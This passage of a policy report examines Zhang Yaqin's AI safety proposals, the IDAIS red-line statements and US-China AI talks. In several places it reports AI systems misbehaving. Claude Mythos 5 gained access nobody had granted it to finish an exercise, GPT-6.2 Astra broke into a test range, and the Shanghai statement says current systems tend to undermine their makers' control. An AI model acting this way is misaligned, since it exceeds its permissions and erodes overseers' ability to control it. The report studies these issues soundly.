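Companies do not generally publish what they spend on safety, so it is hard to tell how far they fall short of either figure. They have a poor record of keeping promises to put resources into safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but dissolved the team within a year.

Even with open accounts, a company could meet the target by relabelling other work as safety research. Training a chatbot not to insult customers, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Zhang's description of the technical work includes making models explainable and considering risk from the start of a system's design, and much ordinary engineering could count as the second. A rule would need a narrower definition and an outside auditor.

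This recommendation seems to have had the least effect on Chinese policy. The security chapter of the May 2026 guidelines calls for research on protecting and testing agents but does not specify what share of any budget should go to it.

### A register and an off switch

The institute's 2024 text would require registration to build, sell or use any AI system above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and models derived from them. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it and all its copies down at once, and governments would cooperate to maintain the ability to do this. The passage repeats the Chinese version of the 2023 statement almost word for word. Zhang left it out of his five recommendations in June.

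The register is meant to tell governments who has powerful models, which they often don't know. The 2023 statement also included proposals for governments to monitor large data centres and require independent audits, but the institute's text omits both. Without them, officials would learn mainly about the developers who chose to come forward.

The threshold is hard to set because nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. A duty to register at the building stage therefore has to rest on a prediction or on something measurable, such as the amount of computing. The first version of TC260's framework, from 2024, took a similar approach to the second option, proposing that developers file records for systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passes a threshold, or that serve particular industries, according to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*. Computing is a poor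 stand-in for capability if training becomes more efficient. If a rule covered every model that takes more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the hundredfold gain in efficiency that Zhang has called for would let a developer build an equally capable model with 10²⁴ calculations without having to register.

A developer can shut down a model kept on its own servers by cutting off access, unless somebody has stolen a copy. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can keep. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it requires powerful hardware but no internet connection. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 99.9 percent of them obey an order to delete it, ten people still have copies, and any of them can put it back online. They are probably the people the order was aimed at. Officials could search for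 the file by its digital fingerprint, but changing one parameter changes the fingerprint.

Governments could still make such a model harder to use. Download sites could remove it and cloud companies could refuse to run it, which would matter most for the largest models. That would limit the number of copies in use, and so the harm, but it would fall well short of the closure of "all copies" that the text requires. China's proposed controls are narrower. Version 2.0 of the framework includes kill switches, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, and under the robot guidelines, machines should have a way to suspend or terminate their operation. Such a switch works only for whoever controls the system, so it can't be used to shut down a copy that someone else controls.

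Zhang also supports open source. In June 2024 he described an industry in which open and commercial models coexist and developers choose between them. The Chinese State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) also promote open source. However, governments cannot recall a powerful model once a company has published it.

The two positions are compatible only if the decisive check comes before a model is published. The 2023 statement called for developers to convince regulators before deployment, and also during training for the most advanced models, that a system would not cross the red lines. The institute's text omits this check. For open-weight models, it would be more useful than the off switch, provided that the tests included altered versions, because users can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards.

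### Bringing governments in early

In the institute's text, Zhang argues that governments should take part from the beginning and help the technology develop, because by the time it is finished it may be too late to regulate. He has met engineers who think the models and algorithms should be finished first and then regulated by the government, and he calls this view wrong. Open-weight models support his argument, because the last chance to act on them comes before release.

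Three years before he called for compulsory registration, Zhang proposed less demanding measures at the online Davos meeting of January 2021. The moderator asked him whether red lines, informal agreements between companies or something else would do most in the near term to make AI responsible. According to Tsinghua AIR's *负责任发展AI技术的前提是各界保持开放型对话* (2021), he put "open and candid dialogue" between governments, academia, industry and non-governmental organisations first, and technical tools for privacy and data bias second.

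Early regulation has drawbacks. Officials who write detailed rules for a young technology may write them for the wrong design, and large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than new ones. Rules that delay a product can also lead to more deaths when the product is safer than what it replaces, as driverless cars appear to be. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, favours narrow laws aimed at typical risks because AI products change quickly.

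Geopolitechs sums up China's approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way". It adds that many Chinese experts think fears of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can always cap an agent's computing power, credit and access. Limits on access failed in both the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents of 2026, which weakens that argument.

Zhang's argument is strongest for telling officials early about test results and accidents, because that doesn't require guessing which design will succeed. It is weaker for detailed product rules. He predicts that new designs will overturn the dominant ones within five years, which is a good reason to write few such rules.

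## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Several of the measures Zhang proposed in 2024 had already appeared in statements he signed with other scientists through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. He started the series in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

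The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, runs the series with local partners. The forum began inside FAR.AI, an American non-profit research group, and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

The meetings last two to four days. Participants discuss research and regulation, agree on a joint text and often present it to policymakers. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes how they finished the text on the first day in Beijing and took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. Not everyone has to sign, and Tsinghua University reported that only some of those at the first meeting did. The wording also seems to change late. In *AI Safety Is A Global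 Public Good*, Nathan Gardels printed a version of the Venice statement in which safety research would eventually receive a third of AI research and development funds. In the official text, the share is only "a significant fraction".

Zhang signed all five statements. The published lists for Oxford and Beijing include him, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists him as a Shanghai signatory. That page omits him from its Venice list, but FAR.AI's page lists him as a Venice signatory. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that he also signed in London.

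### The Beijing red lines

The Oxford statement of October 2023 warned that AI may threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. It called for coordinated global action, with registration and shutdown rules in each country, and for red lines, though it did not propose any. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets out five lines and leaves room for more. Twenty-four experts signed it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*.

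| Red line | What no AI system should do |
|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence unduly |
| Weapons | Make anyone substantially more able to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention |
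| Cyberattack | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines |

Zhang's text of June 2024 repeats the lines on self-copying or self-improvement and on seeking power.

The lines on replication, cyberattack and deception limit what a system is able to do, even if it never does it, so a laboratory test can show that a model has crossed one. By that standard, models have probably crossed the cyberattack line. The best evidence is GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range, because a similar break-in could cost a real company a lot of money, although one might have defenders on watch.

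The weapons line is harder to judge because it depends on the word "substantially". The founders' London statement reports that the best AI systems outperform PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens, but it does not say whether they have crossed the line. The power-seeking line is also hard to judge because it depends on the word "unduly". Claude Mythos 5 gained access that nobody had given it, but it did so to finish an exercise, and the line's wording doesn't specify whether the motive matters.

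The self-improvement line depends on what counts as "explicit human approval". In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

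The Beijing wording covers this kind of work because it includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. If approval means a person's consent to each code change, the remaining 12 percent of changes could be a breach, unless somebody reviewed them before they went in. The published figure doesn't show whether anyone did, since a person can approve a change without having helped to make it. If approval means consent to train and release each new model, DeepMind is well within the limit as long as its managers make those decisions.

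The second reading is more natural, but it makes the line weak. AI could do 99 percent of the work on its successor, and one manager's signature would still count as approval. The statement also requires human "assistance", which would rule out a fully automated laboratory, but it sets no minimum. On this reading, DeepMind does not appear to have crossed the line, but regulators cannot use the line to tell how close DeepMind has come.

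### Venice and Shanghai on enforcement

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, proposed a partial remedy. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. For self-improvement, a regulator might set one at the point where people contribute to fewer than half of a laboratory's code changes. Models below a threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the design is safe.

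Such an argument is hard to make for rare failures. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, testers need about three million independent trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use. The statement acknowledges that testing gives only a coarse picture, and also calls for monitoring after release.

The Venice statement mainly calls for states to prepare for emergencies together. Each state would set up an authority to register models and respond to incidents, and an international body would coordinate these authorities. Portside's *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’*, a reprinted New York Times report, quotes one participant, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, asking, if somebody found a model improving itself, "who are you going to call?" The statement also calls for research into how states could check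 each other's claims about their AI. It describes AI safety as a "global public good", a phrase the Oxford statement had already used.

Participants at the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai asked developers to prove that their systems are safe and governments to set red lines that others can verify. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design. Much of this repeated earlier statements, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) observed. But the earlier statements described loss of control largely as a future risk, while the Shanghai statement said that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' control. Zhang made much the same claim in his editorial later that year.

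### London's one-year forecast

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Its statement is mainly about people misusing AI but also mentions loss of control. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement, which forecasts that non-state actors with minimal capacity, including criminal groups and lone individuals, will gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. The statement also forecasts that biological misuse will follow more slowly, but gives no date.

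Its main requests are these.

| | Cyberattack | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test models above agreed thresholds before release, and delay release where necessary | Give authorities early access to test dangerous models, under tiered rules like those for laboratories |
| Access | Let trusted defenders in first; check the identity of users of the most dangerous models | Restrict dangerous abilities and data to vetted users |
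| Open-weight models | Use delays above all here, because nobody can reverse a release | Filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data |
| Wider defence | Protect critical infrastructure, share warnings and modernise old software | Make screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA compulsory; improve detection and containment |

The signatories want a legal agreement, not only voluntary promises, to set the cyber thresholds that trigger testing and delay. This demand is more specific about open-weight models than any of Zhang's five recommendations of June 2024. It would also be awkward for the Chinese government, which promotes open source.

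The forecast runs until April 2027. In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand similarly warned that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available within the year, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. By December, a publicly available model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the necessary ability, though a criminal would still have to get past its safeguards. The forecast therefore looks likely to come true in some form, but people may disagree about whether it has come true because the statement never lists the "certain" capabilities.

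The change of subject may make cooperation easier. A criminal gang with a powerful hacking tool could attack a hospital in Shanghai or Chicago, so both governments would gain from stopping it even if they distrusted each other. But if they agreed to limit their own most advanced models, each would have to give up something the other might secretly keep.

### What Zhang signed elsewhere and what he says alone

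In May 2023 Zhang also signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with 24 others, and the journal Science published it in May 2024. The University of Oxford (2024) presented the paper as a warning, on the eve of an AI summit in Seoul, that governments were doing too little about the risks. In September 2025 he signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026.

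An October 2025 statement went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. It is unconfirmed whether Zhang signed it. None of the five dialogues called for such a ban, so his support for them doesn't show that he would favour one.

Zhang accepted the statements he signed, but his own emphasis is often different. Less than two weeks after the Beijing statement repeated the call for a third of research budgets to go to safety, he publicly asked for a tenth. The joint statements warn of catastrophe for all humanity, but when speaking for himself, he has named a world split into separate AI systems as the greatest risk. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not mention his three stages or discuss robots. The claim that risk rises when AI moves into physical and biological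 systems is therefore his own, and the prominence of his fellow signatories does not support it.

### Whether the statements matter

These statements are not binding. The signatories in Beijing included the head of research at ByteDance and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, but signing did not commit their companies to anything. Governments can also ignore the statements, and those that fear falling behind have a reason to.

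Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues that states now compete over how to define AI risk. They may agree that some AI is unacceptable but dispute which AI that is, since any definition will restrict some countries more than others. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that verification can't remove the politics, because people still have to decide where to set the red lines and whose test data to use. Dong still wants Chinese, American and other scientists to work out together what evidence a developer should provide and how outsiders can check it without seeing a model's weights or trade secrets.

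Later attempts to draw red lines support the first part of this argument. Participants at talks in Athens in December 2025 discussed loss of control, weapons and cyberattack, as the Beijing group had, but also human rights, autonomous weapons and the manipulation of children. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) notes that its specific red lines did not have full consensus. Governments also have other priorities. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, they were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first in consultations before one of 2026's international AI meetings, while most other groups put safety first.

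Supporters of the dialogues reply that they are meant to prepare for official negotiations. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings Track 2, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes them as a way to explore ideas that governments can't or won't discuss in public. Gardels compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. He credits Pugwash with influencing several arms control treaties, including the partial ban on nuclear tests, which came six years after the first conference. IDAIS is only three years old. However, a treaty on AI would be harder to verify, because instruments could detect many nuclear explosions from another country, whereas a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever model it is training. Any comparable treaty on AI would therefore need the research on verification that the Venice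 meeting requested.

There is some evidence that the ideas have spread. Chinese officials attended the Beijing meeting, and a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described their attendance as tacit endorsement. A World Economic Forum article (2025) proposed its own red lines for AI behaviour and noted that the Beijing statement took a similar approach. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines for cyberattack, self-replication, deception and uncontrolled AI research, and used it to evaluate 18 models. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, have drawn on the IDAIS statements for their policies. It gives no example, and as a founder he has an interest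 in the claim.

Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026 contained his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. DigiChina doubts that Chinese leaders mean the same thing by "loss of control" as safety researchers do. The leaders may be concerned more broadly with preserving human judgement and power.

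The US–China talks of 2026 offer a better test because the governments' results can be compared with the scientists' requests. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September. The channel resembles the Venice request for authorities that would report incidents and coordinate their response, but a channel between two governments falls well short of an international body.

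The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Neither phrase specifies anything that a developer must stop doing. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

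It isn't clear that IDAIS caused these results, though they fit the view that scientists can help prepare for government talks. The governments had their own reasons to talk, including a year of AI break-ins and warnings from intelligence agencies. Bessent's point about military decisions, which is not among the Beijing red lines, is closer to the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
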